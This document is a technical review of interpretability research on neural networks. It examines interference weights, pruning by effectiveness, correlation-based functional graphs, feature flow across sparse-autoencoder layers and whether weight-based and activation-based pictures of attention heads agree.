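Effectiveness does not show whether the change makes the predictions better or worse. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when it is removed, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. For a weight to a logit, the increase on a single token is

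log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if the target token is the correct one

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), if it is not

The logarithm is always negative for a positive weight from an active source, so a positive weight toward a token that is never correct can only do harm.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But its largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit favors the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell down the list and plausible capital-letter endings took the top places, with "T" first and "E" second.

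This example is especially convincing because "IN" and "utions" are tokens in the model's own vocabulary, not learned features. A strange weight between two transcoder features could be the result of a poor transcoder.

Large weights aren't always misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favor a Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights favor tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

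Raw weights can be misleading, as they are for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to certain positions. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant total. The most effective weights include strong negative ones from other kinds of white space, such as spaces. The input from attention indicates that the surrounding text is code, for white space of every kind, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to anything but line breaks. ERA could miss such weights. Turner and colleagues' measure includes them because, for weights to features, it recalculates whether the feature would be active without the weight.

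Apart from this, they found that effectiveness and an adapted form of expected attribution gave quite similar results. They do not consider a more precise score a priority.

### How many weights are left?

In a sample of 1,111 weights of all six kinds, the most effective were all helpful and scored at least ten times as high as any harmful weight of the same kind. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, so effectiveness alone could not separate the two.

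Turner and colleagues next removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats on new text. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1 per cent less probability on a typical prediction.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

These increases in loss are small, since the complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats and guessing every token with equal probability gives 8.32. Removing weights in order of size, smallest first, worked much worse at every pruning level. But pruning 70 per cent still leaves about 99 million weights, and when the team pruned the model to 1 per cent of its weights, roughly the size of the original transformer, its predictions became much worse.

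A better score probably would not help much, because many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness and 12.7 per cent had no effect. Many of the positive values were too close to zero to be distinguished from chance, but even without them, tens of per cent of the weights were helpful. Most contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. Even the smaller share is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a larger or smaller effect.

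In the same sample, the combined harm of the harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the combined benefit of the helpful ones. Interference is therefore a serious obstacle to interpreting the largest weights, but removing it still leaves a large graph. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of units keeps the graph large. If many tokens are treated alike because they belong to one language or one part of speech, a few weights between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. They also note that some of their transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things.

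### When interference helps

In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, most features occur independently, so overlap between them is mainly a nuisance. Words in real text are correlated, and a network can take advantage of this. Suppose that two features always occur together with the same strength. A network can store both in one dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71, which makes all four virtual weights 0.5. It then reconstructs the first feature as

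0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂

which is exactly right, because f₁ and f₂ are equal. Removing the weight between the two features would halve the result.

This weight counts as interference under some definitions but not others. A network with a dimension for each feature could copy each one with no weight between them, so the 0.5 is interference compared with that ideal. But it is a useful connection when judged by its effect on the loss. Turner and colleagues use the loss, so they would not call it an interference weight.

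*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports constructive interference of this kind in networks trained on word occurrences in Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had to compress this list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When a passage contained both "December" and "Christmas", the overlap between their directions helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

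The clearest case was "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct when given that word alone. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. When those other words appear in a passage that does not mention the Beatles, the ReLU and a negative constant usually prevent a false response.

Constructive interference was more common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. In the two-feature example, the squared weights add up to 1 if both features share a dimension and 2 if each has its own, so the penalty favors sharing. The networks of Prieto and colleagues are much simpler than language models, but language models also have correlated features, and developers often train them with such a penalty. Discarding every weight between overlapping features could therefore remove useful connections.

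Whether an overlap has any effect, good or bad, depends on how often the features are active together and how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate these factors. They define the effective interference between two features of a sparse autoencoder as

overlap of directions × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their activations on those inputs

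Two directions with an overlap of 0.8 have no effective interference if their features never occur together. An overlap of only 0.1 gives an effective interference of 0.08 if both features are active on 20 per cent of inputs and the product of their activations averages 4 on those inputs. Like TWERA, effective interference multiplies a fixed geometric quantity by an activation statistic. But it applies to pairs of features in the same layer and is symmetric, so it does not describe how one feature influences the other.

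Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the feature directions overlapped more overall, while effective interference peaked early and then fell. Their analysis suggests that training separates the directions of features that are often active together and lets other pairs overlap. Likewise, the largest unwanted weights in the toy model joined features that never occurred together.

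Effective interference remained, however. In autoencoders that used separate directions for detecting and reconstructing features, the absolute values of the interactions between features added up to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's total squared size. Costa and Tolooshams call the positive interactions constructive only because they make the reconstructed vector longer. A longer vector may be more or less accurate, so the sign of an interaction does not show whether it helps the model.

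## What do graphs of activation correlations reveal?

Many researchers map a network from its activations alone, without looking at its weights. They borrow the procedure from brain imaging:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activation of every chosen unit on every input.
2. Correlate every pair of units.
3. Turn the correlations into a graph, usually by taking absolute values and keeping only the strongest.
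4. Measure the graph, for example by counting each unit's links or by searching for communities, which are groups with many links inside and few to the rest.

### What each step discards

The second step loses the direction of any influence, and taking absolute values also removes the sign of the correlation. A pair of units that rise together then looks the same as a pair in which one falls whenever the other rises.

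A threshold removes weak links, which can matter jointly. Suppose a unit adds up 100 independent inputs with equal weights and variances. Each input has a correlation of 0.1 with the sum, so a threshold of 0.2 would remove the links between the unit and all its inputs. Some researchers keep a fixed share of the pairs instead, but this produces the same number of links even if all the correlations are noise.

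Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, applied an early version of this procedure to small image classifiers. A network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units has 79,800 pairs of units, and keeping 2.5 per cent of them leaves 1,995 links. To keep the graph connected, they first chose the 399 links that join all 400 units into a tree with the largest possible total correlation, so some of the links they kept may be weaker than others they left out.

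### Small worlds

A small-world network combines tight clusters with short paths between distant nodes. Clustering is the share of pairs of a node's neighbors that are connected to each other. Zhang and colleagues divided each graph's clustering and average path length by those of a comparable random graph, then divided the first ratio by the second. A network with a result above 1 counts as a small world. They got 3 to 5 for networks trained on handwritten digits or color photographs, and 1.6 to 2.6 for networks trained on pictures of clothing. They concluded that information travels efficiently through these networks, as it does in the brain.

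This doesn't follow, because signals do not travel along correlations. A short path in the graph may lead from one unit to another in the same layer, or back to an earlier layer, where no signal can go. Correlation graphs also tend to be clustered whatever the network does. If r₁₂ and r₂₃ are the correlations of a unit with two others, the correlation between those two must be at least

r₁₂r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

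If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A random graph has no such constraint, so a correlation graph can easily be more clustered than a random one, even when its units don't interact. For example, if 100 units in one layer copy ten independent inputs, ten units to each, the graph consists of ten perfect clusters, although no unit influences any other.

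Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, connected small-world structure to reasoning. They gave language models 400 abstract puzzles and recorded each attention head's query vector, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. They compared pairs of heads using canonical correlations, which measure the correlation between the best-matched combinations of each head's dimensions. They kept the top quarter of pairs as links and calculated an index similar to the earlier one. The table shows results for the harder of two puzzle levels.

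| Model | Loss per answer token | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.24 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.58 | 0.93 |

The better models have a higher index, but they are also larger, and the table would look the same if the index grew with size. Across seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19 as the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37, but anything that increases steadily during training would show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues also tried several densities and chose to keep a quarter of the pairs because that setting gave consistent comparisons between model families.

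It is unclear what a link means in these graphs. A head computes its query from the residual stream before it moves any information, so two heads with similar queries are reading similar information, but neither necessarily affects the other. The similarity score adds up the canonical correlations after magnifying the high ones, so a head whose activity spreads over more dimensions can score higher with every other head. Chance also contributes a good deal to the score, since with 400 puzzles and 100 dimensions per head, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated heads would be about 0.87.

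### Telling networks and texts apart

A correlation graph may still help characterize a network as a whole, even if its links do not represent influence. In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) use every threshold instead of choosing one. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, links disappear, loops break and the graph splits into more pieces. They record the thresholds at which these events happen, sort them, and compare two networks by matching the sorted lists. Because the comparison ignores which unit is which, it can be applied to networks trained from different random starting points, but it cannot identify any particular pair of units.

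They trained 80 networks on each of three image datasets. A quarter used dropout (which switches off random units during training), a quarter used batch normalization (which rescales activations), a quarter penalized large weights, and a quarter used none of these. All four kinds were about equally accurate. When an algorithm sorted the 80 graphs into four clusters, the average purity (the share of graphs that belong to the most common kind in their cluster) was 0.78 to 0.88. Comparing the correlation tables entry by entry gave a purity of only 0.32 to 0.51, presumably because the first unit of one network has no special relation to the first unit of another.

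In a second experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu made a separate graph for each class of image, such as each handwritten digit, and sorted the graphs into ten clusters. The best method in each setting reached a purity of 0.47 to 0.64, which is well above chance. Random clusters of 20 graphs would score about 0.2, rather than the 0.1 that Songdechakraiwut and Wu give, because purity is the share of graphs that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

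So the correlations differ by training method and image class, but these differences may have little to do with how the links are arranged. In a network with 192 hidden units, 191 of the 18,336 correlations go into one list and the rest into the other. Matching the sorted lists is therefore close to comparing two histograms of correlation sizes, and a plain histogram would have been a natural baseline. The researchers used six baselines, all of them other ways of comparing the same correlation tables. They did not test average activations or run any interventions.

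In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared graphs with activations. They gave language models passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens and correlated the activations of one layer's units across the tokens of each passage, producing one graph per passage. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to predict the language model's perplexity from the graph. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it is high for passages the model predicts badly. The table shows how much of the variation in perplexity the better of two probes explained on new passages.

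| Model | Probe on activations | Probe on correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | 91% |
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42% | 91% |

With 1 per cent of the links left, the graphs still explained more than 60 per cent. They also predicted the year of an artwork or the location of a place mentioned in the text more accurately than average activations did.

The correlations contain information that the activation probes did not use. But a layer of Pythia-160M has 768 units and 294,528 pairs of units, so the graph probe receives far more numbers. An average activation also leaves out how a unit varies within a passage. A fairer baseline would describe how each unit varies on its own, for example by how much it changes from one token to the next. Passage length could also explain some of the result, because it affects both the correlations and the model's predictions. Correlations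 between unrelated units are typically about 0.06 with 256 independent observations and 0.03 with 1,024, and longer passages give the model more context for its predictions.

All the units in these graphs are in the same layer, so no link can represent one unit influencing another. The units are also coordinates of the model's hidden state, so rotating the residual stream would change the graph. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a rotation leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

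### Groups of neurons that share a topic

Activations can also show how to divide neurons into groups. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models using co-activation instead of pairwise correlations. The researchers recorded each neuron's average absolute activation on each of 7,000 texts. Their algorithm assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one module, then moves them one at a time to increase a score. One term in the score increases when neurons are more active on the texts in their own module, and a second prevents any module from becoming very small.

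A language model then described the common features of the texts that most activated each module. With ten modules, one was about algorithmic programming. With twenty, that module split into narrower ones, including one for debugging and one for system programming.

To test the modules, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize seven categories of text, such as math and translation, from the average activation of each module. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it classified 82 per cent of new texts correctly, compared with 14 per cent expected from guessing. Modules from k-means, a standard clustering method, gave 79 per cent, so a much simpler procedure captured most of the information. The researchers also present a chart in which each module is most active on its own texts, but this is weak evidence because the algorithm was designed to find that arrangement.

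These results show that the neurons in a module respond to similar subjects, but not that the neurons work together or that the model needs them for those subjects. The programming neurons might respond to code without helping the model write it. Disabling a module and testing the model on several subjects would help settle this, but the study reports no such experiment.

### Removing the best-connected units

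Zheng and colleagues set 1 per cent of the units in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the largest model, this meant about 51 of 5,120 units. Removing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, while removing the units with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20 per cent. Removing the hubs, the units with the strongest links to others, lowered it by 45 to 70 per cent.

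The high-activation group is a useful control because zeroing a very active unit disturbs later layers more than zeroing a quiet one. Hubs mattered even more, so the graph identified important units better than activation size did. The hubs were also mostly the same whatever the text, with nearly 40 of the top 50 appearing in every passage. But the experiment removed units rather than the links between them. A unit that correlates with many others may simply carry a signal that is shared across much of the layer and that later layers may rely on.

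Huang and colleagues tested their graphs by pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, they found that the heads with the most effect on the loss tended to have links concentrated in few communities, so they deleted fewer weights from heads and layers with this pattern and more from the others. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen3 8B on Wikipedia text after they deleted 70 per cent of its weights, using two existing methods to choose the individual weights.

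| How they spread the deletions | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 30.1 | 71.1 |
| By layer scores only | 30.3 | 58.3 |
| By head scores only | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| By both | 20.1 | 52.6 |

Using both scores worked best and also beat two competing ways of spreading deletions across layers. But using the head scores alone was worse than ignoring the graph, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis that a head's position in the graph shows how important it is. A useful further baseline would protect heads according to their effect on the loss, which Huang and colleagues had already estimated.

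In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) prune whole units while trying to preserve the output layer's functional connectivity. For each class of image, they compare the output layer's graph on correctly classified images with its graph on misclassified ones. They extract the main patterns in these differences, score units in earlier layers by how well their weights align with the patterns, and remove the low-scoring units. They then retrain only the output layer.

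They measure similarity with the cosine, which, unlike the Pearson correlation, does not subtract each unit's average. This can create links between unrelated units. For example, two independent units that are each equally likely to be 1 or 3 have a correlation of 0 but a cosine of 0.8.

Removing 70 per cent of the network did not reduce accuracy in two of six tests, but reduced it by 19 and 20 percentage points in two others. The pruning method beat three competitors in four of the five tests that included them. In a language model that sorts news articles, it recovered more accuracy than random pruning but was only competitive with ranking neurons by the size of their weights. The method's score combines the graph with weights, so good results do not show how much the graph contributes.

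### Features that persist from layer to layer

Correlations between layers of a transformer have an additional source, because layers only add to the residual stream. For any direction in the stream,

reading after the layer = reading before it + what the layer adds

If the layer adds nothing in that direction, the two readings have a correlation of 1. If it adds unrelated variation with a tenth of the original variance, the correlation is still 0.95. A near-perfect correlation between features in neighboring layers may therefore mean only that the layer between them did not change the feature.

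Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found many features in GPT-2 small that persist across layers. They used sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer and correlated the features of neighboring layers over 10 million tokens. A feature for panic and anxiety in the first layer had close counterparts in each of the next several layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. An ablation would probably confirm these links, because removing a feature from the residual stream also removes it from later layers. The earlier feature does influence the later ones, but only because the stream carries it forward, without any new computation.

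Balcells and colleagues also looked for features that combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were, one for the Baltic region and another mainly for Estonian place names. This resembles a logical AND, but the same pattern would appear if the word "Estonia" activated all three separately. When they ablated features, the size of the effect on the next layer was only weakly related to the correlation. They concluded that their links often point to causal relationships but should be treated mainly as correlations.

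More than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.95, rising to about 80 per cent in later layers. A feature can lack a match because the next layer's autoencoder divided up the same information differently, so the model does not necessarily compute all of these afresh. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. Balcells and colleagues checked whether missing features were in what the next autoencoder failed to reconstruct and found no sign of this, but they too suggest that some features split or merge.

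Another way to match features is by direction. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare the directions that autoencoders learn for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at different layers. A feature probably persisted from the previous layer if it points the same way as a feature in that layer's residual stream, and the MLP probably added it if it points the same way as a feature of the MLP output. This comparison requires no activation data once the autoencoders are trained, but two features can share a direction without being active on the same tokens.

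Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested how many links this approach misses. They searched Pythia-160M for triples consisting of a feature already in the stream, a feature that the next MLP adds, and a target feature in the stream afterwards. They scored each triple by

average target when both are active − average when the first is active − average when the second is active + overall average

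and divided the result by the target's standard deviation. Like the measure of joint influence in the first section, this is zero if the two contributions simply add up under independent activation. They then removed the MLP feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations.

Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. When the MLP feature closely matched the target in direction (a cosine of at least 0.7), 70 per cent of triples had strong effects, compared with 15 per cent overall. But in 88 per cent of the triples with strong effects, neither earlier feature matched the target this closely. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, that share was 54 per cent.

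Matching by direction therefore finds persistent features and direct writing, but it misses many cases in which an MLP feature changes a target with a different direction. These ablations removed only the MLP feature, so they do not show that the stream feature in each triple mattered. In a smaller test, however, removing the stream feature strongly changed the MLP feature in 92 per cent of 4,096 top-ranked pairs.

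## Do weights and activations give the same picture of a trained network?

Researchers compare summaries of a network's weights and activations, and these summaries can differ even though the weights determine the activations on every input. Li and colleagues calculated a structural and a functional graph for the attention heads of three language models and found almost no overall correlation between the two graphs.

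### Two graphs of the same heads

Their structural measure is the top half of the composition score:

strength = ‖W₂W₁‖

They calculate it for the later head's queries, keys and values and add the three results. The composition score also divides by the sizes of the two matrices. Without that step, a head with large weights has strong connections to every later head, and doubling its OV matrix doubles the strength of all those connections.

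The functional graph contains the correlations between heads' output lengths described in the first section, corrected for the length of the residual stream. Structure–function coupling is the correlation between structural strength and functional connectivity across all pairs of heads in different layers. A value of 1 would mean the functional correlations rise in exact proportion to the structural strengths.

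In Llama-3.1-8B the coupling was 0.075, so a linear relationship with structural strength accounts for about 0.6 per cent (0.075²) of the variation in functional connectivity. Coupling fell from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the last.

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads. Their overall coupling was −0.03 and 0.00, respectively, but it followed opposite patterns across layers. In GPT-2 small, coupling was highest in the middle and late layers, at 0.20 in each. In Pythia-160M, it was 0.40 in the early layers and −0.07 in the late ones.

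Structural and functional connectivity also agree weakly in human brains, as they do in transformers. Pathak and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the structural and functional graphs of all 196 brains they studied. However, brain scans measure both kinds of connectivity imperfectly, while a language model's weights are known exactly.

An overall value near zero can hide a strong relationship within each part of the network. Here is an example with four pairs of heads:

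| Pair | Layers | Structural strength | Functional correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Early | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Late | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | Late | 5 | 0.2 |

In each half, the stronger pair has the higher correlation, but the coupling across all four pairs is exactly zero because the late pairs are stronger but less correlated overall. Pairs whose heads are in different thirds of the network also matter. If both heads must be in the same third, the three values for a 12-layer model cover only 2,592 of its 9,504 pairs.

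Li and colleagues suggest that activity in Llama's early layers follows the wiring more closely than activity in its late layers. GPT-2 small does not fit this pattern, so the pattern is not a general rule about depth. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M to training, since the two models have the same shape and processed the same text in the experiment. But their architectures also differ in how they encode token positions. With only one trained copy of each model, we also can't tell how much the pattern across layers would change if a model were retrained from a different random start.

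### What the two measures leave out

Structural strength is never negative, but correlations can be, so positive and negative correlations can cancel out when we calculate the coupling. Suppose two pairs of heads have a strength of 0 and a correlation of 0, and two other pairs have a strength of 2 and correlations of 0.6 and −0.6. The coupling is 0, even though both strongly connected pairs have strong correlations. If we ignored the signs of the correlations, the coupling would be 1.

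Measuring only the length of a head's output also discards its direction, which may be what matters to later heads. Merullo and colleagues describe an example in GPT-2 small, where the output of certain heads determines which of two names a later head avoids copying. The main component of such a head writes along a single line. Moving its output one way along the line makes the later head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way makes it avoid the second. The functional graph treats two outputs of equal length on opposite sides of zero as the same activity, even though they have opposite effects.

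The two graphs also cover different tokens. A head takes its query from the current token, and its keys and values from both the current token and earlier ones. The structural strength includes connections through queries, keys and values, while the functional graph only compares the activity of two heads at the same token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small involved in the name task described earlier. In the example "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a cup to", duplicate token heads act at the second "Tom" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". They read this signal from the second "Tom" and use it to make name mover heads, which also act at "to", less likely to copy "Tom". Correlating activity token by token could detect the link from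 the S-inhibition heads to the name mover heads. It is badly suited to the link from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, because they act at different tokens.

Neither graph includes MLP layers, although one head can affect another through them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their structural measure shows what a connection could carry rather than what it carries on a given input.

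### Heads that share their inputs

The two graphs agreed much better in a test of heads that cannot affect each other. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in eight groups of four. The heads in a group share key and value matrices but have separate query and output matrices. Before collecting any data from the model, Li and colleagues predicted that these groups would be visible in both graphs.

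As expected, the grouping of attention heads was visible in both graphs. Within a layer, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups. An algorithm that searched the functional graph for communities put an average of 79.5 per cent of each group's heads in the same community, compared with 68.5 per cent when the grouping was shuffled within layers. In the structural graph, heads in the same group had nearly identical lists of incoming connections, partly because they share key and value matrices. Their lists for queries, which use separate matrices, were also slightly more alike within groups (a cosine of 0.981) than between them (0.958).

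But heads in one layer run in parallel, so the correlation of 0.360 cannot reflect influence between them. Heads that share a value matrix extract the same information from the residual stream, so they tend to write large outputs at the same tokens. Controlling for the stream's length does not remove this correlation, because the length is only one number per token. Two heads that both respond to French text will still be correlated even if the stream has the same length for French and English tokens.

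Weights can therefore predict correlations well if researchers compare the right weights. In a linear layer whose inputs have covariance Σ, the outputs have covariance WΣWᵀ, which depends on how similar the units' incoming weights are. The coupling statistic instead uses only the weights on links between units, and it leaves out all pairs within a layer, including those for which this test found the clearest agreement.

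### Recovering the roles of heads

Li and colleagues also searched GPT-2 small's functional graph for communities and compared them with the circuit described above, whose 26 heads have seven different roles. They recorded activity on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text rather than sentences written for the task.

They scored the match in two ways. Normalized mutual information is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role, and 1 if each determines the other. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that are in the most common community for their role. Purity can be high even if community and role are unrelated. For example, it is 1 if all heads are in one community.

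| Communities from | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, uncorrected correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained model, corrected for the stream's length | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model with roles shuffled (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The trained model did better than both controls, so the functional graph contains some information about roles. The difference in purity is about four heads, with 21 or 22 of the 26 in the majority community for their role, compared with 18 in the random network. For mutual information, the shuffled roles are the better baseline because they use the same communities as the real test. Against that baseline, the improvement is from 0.17 to about 0.4, rather than from 0.05.

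Neither control tests whether the communities simply reflect depth. Heads with the same role are close together in the network, as the published list of heads shows (layers are numbered from 0 to 11):

| Role | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 7, 8, 8 |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 9, 10 |
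| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 |

Grouping the heads by layer alone, in three equal blocks of four layers, gives a mutual information of 0.57 with the roles and a purity of 0.88, both better than the functional graph. A random network has the same layers but none of the roles that training produced, and shuffling the roles among all 26 heads breaks their connection with depth, so neither comparison rules out depth as the reason the functional graph matches the roles. A stricter test would shuffle roles only between heads in the same or neighboring layers.

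Even a perfect score would not identify the links in the circuit. The links that Wang and colleagues traced run mainly between heads with different roles, from duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads and from those to name mover heads. If each community contained heads with the same role, the heads they send information to would mostly be in other communities. So the better an algorithm groups heads by role, the more of the circuit's links run between communities instead of within them.

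Li and colleagues reasonably present their graphs as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. Heads that behave alike are good candidates for a shared role, but finding which heads they influence requires a different method.

### Earlier comparisons in image classifiers

Five years earlier, researchers had grouped the units of image classifiers by weights and by activations. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used weights alone. They treated a network as a graph whose edges are the absolute values of its weights, and looked for groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Their measure adds up, over all groups,

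total weight of edges leaving the group / total weight of edges at each of its units

and a lower value means more distinct groups. They compared each trained network with copies in which the weights of each layer had been shuffled. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on how they had been trained.

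Training had therefore arranged the weights in a way that their sizes alone do not explain. But rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change which group the neuron fits best without changing the function the network computes.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared weight clusters with activation clusters. To find the activation clusters, they built a graph in which the edge between two units was the squared Spearman (rank) correlation of their activations before the ReLU. This graph could connect any two units, whereas the weight graph could connect only units in neighboring layers. They ran the same clustering algorithm on both graphs and split each cluster by layer.

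They tested the clusters in two ways. In the lesion test, they disabled a cluster and measured the fall in accuracy. In the visualization test, they generated an image to activate the cluster's units as strongly as possible. A high total activation suggests that the units respond to related features. In both tests, they compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer, and combined the rankings into one score per network. Chance would give a score of 0.98, and higher scores mean more clusters stood out than expected. The table shows results for clusters found in the network as a whole.

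| Network and images | Lesions, weight clusters | Lesions, activation clusters | Visualization, weight clusters | Visualization, activation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

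Hod and colleagues saw no clear difference between weight clusters and activation clusters, which somewhat surprised them because weight clusters use no information about the network's activity. Their conclusion is fair for lesions, but in the visualization test, activation clusters did much better on CIFAR-10. When the team clustered that network layer by layer, weight clusters scored 1.00, which is about chance, and activation clusters scored 2.67. This test may favor activation clusters, since units that respond to the same images are easy to excite with a single image.

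A score can also be high when the typical cluster isn't special. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cluster of either kind was less important than a random group, but unusually many clusters were very important.

More importantly for the comparison, they did not test whether the two methods group the same units together. The methods could score similarly and still produce completely different clusters, just as grouping a company's employees by department and by office might produce different groups that both matter to the business.

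One of their examples does suggest that weights and activations agree. They trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side, with the last digit of the sum as the correct answer. In the first layer, almost all clusters responded mainly to one half of the picture, whether they were found using weights or activations. Both methods should work on this task, which divides more neatly than most. Units that respond to the left half have large weights from the same pixels, and they are correlated with each other but not with units that respond to the right half, because the two digits are chosen independently.

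### Similar inputs or similar effects

Similarity between units can be defined in more than one way. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped units using four measures, each with and without an adjustment for how strongly individual units vary or respond. The last column shows what each measure reduces to in a linear network, where W₁ contains the weights from the inputs to the units and W₂ the weights from the units to the outputs.

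| Two units are similar if | Type | In a linear network |
|---|---|---|
| their activations vary together | Upstream | W₁ΣW₁ᵀ |
| the same small changes to the input affect them | Upstream | W₁W₁ᵀ |
| they affect the same outputs | Downstream | W₂ᵀW₂ |
| the effect of one on the loss depends on the other | Downstream | 2W₂ᵀW₂, for squared error |

The upstream measures depend on incoming weights and the downstream measures on outgoing ones, so nothing forces them to agree. Take four units between two uncorrelated inputs and two outputs, with all weights equal to 1:

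| Unit | Reads | Feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left input | First output |
| 2 | Left input | Second output |
| 3 | Right input | First output |
| 4 | Right input | Second output |

None of the four units affects any of the others. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, as do units 3 and 4, so upstream measures produce the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Downstream measures produce {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The two groupings score equally well on the weight graph. Putting units 1 and 2 with the left input and the first output, and everything else in a second group, gives 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 on the measure of Filan and colleagues. Swapping units 2 and 3 also gives 0.5, and no other division into two groups does better.

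Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using different kinds and amounts of regularization, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. Measures of the same type usually gave broadly the same clusters, but upstream and downstream clusters had little in common. The researchers had expected all the measures to broadly agree.

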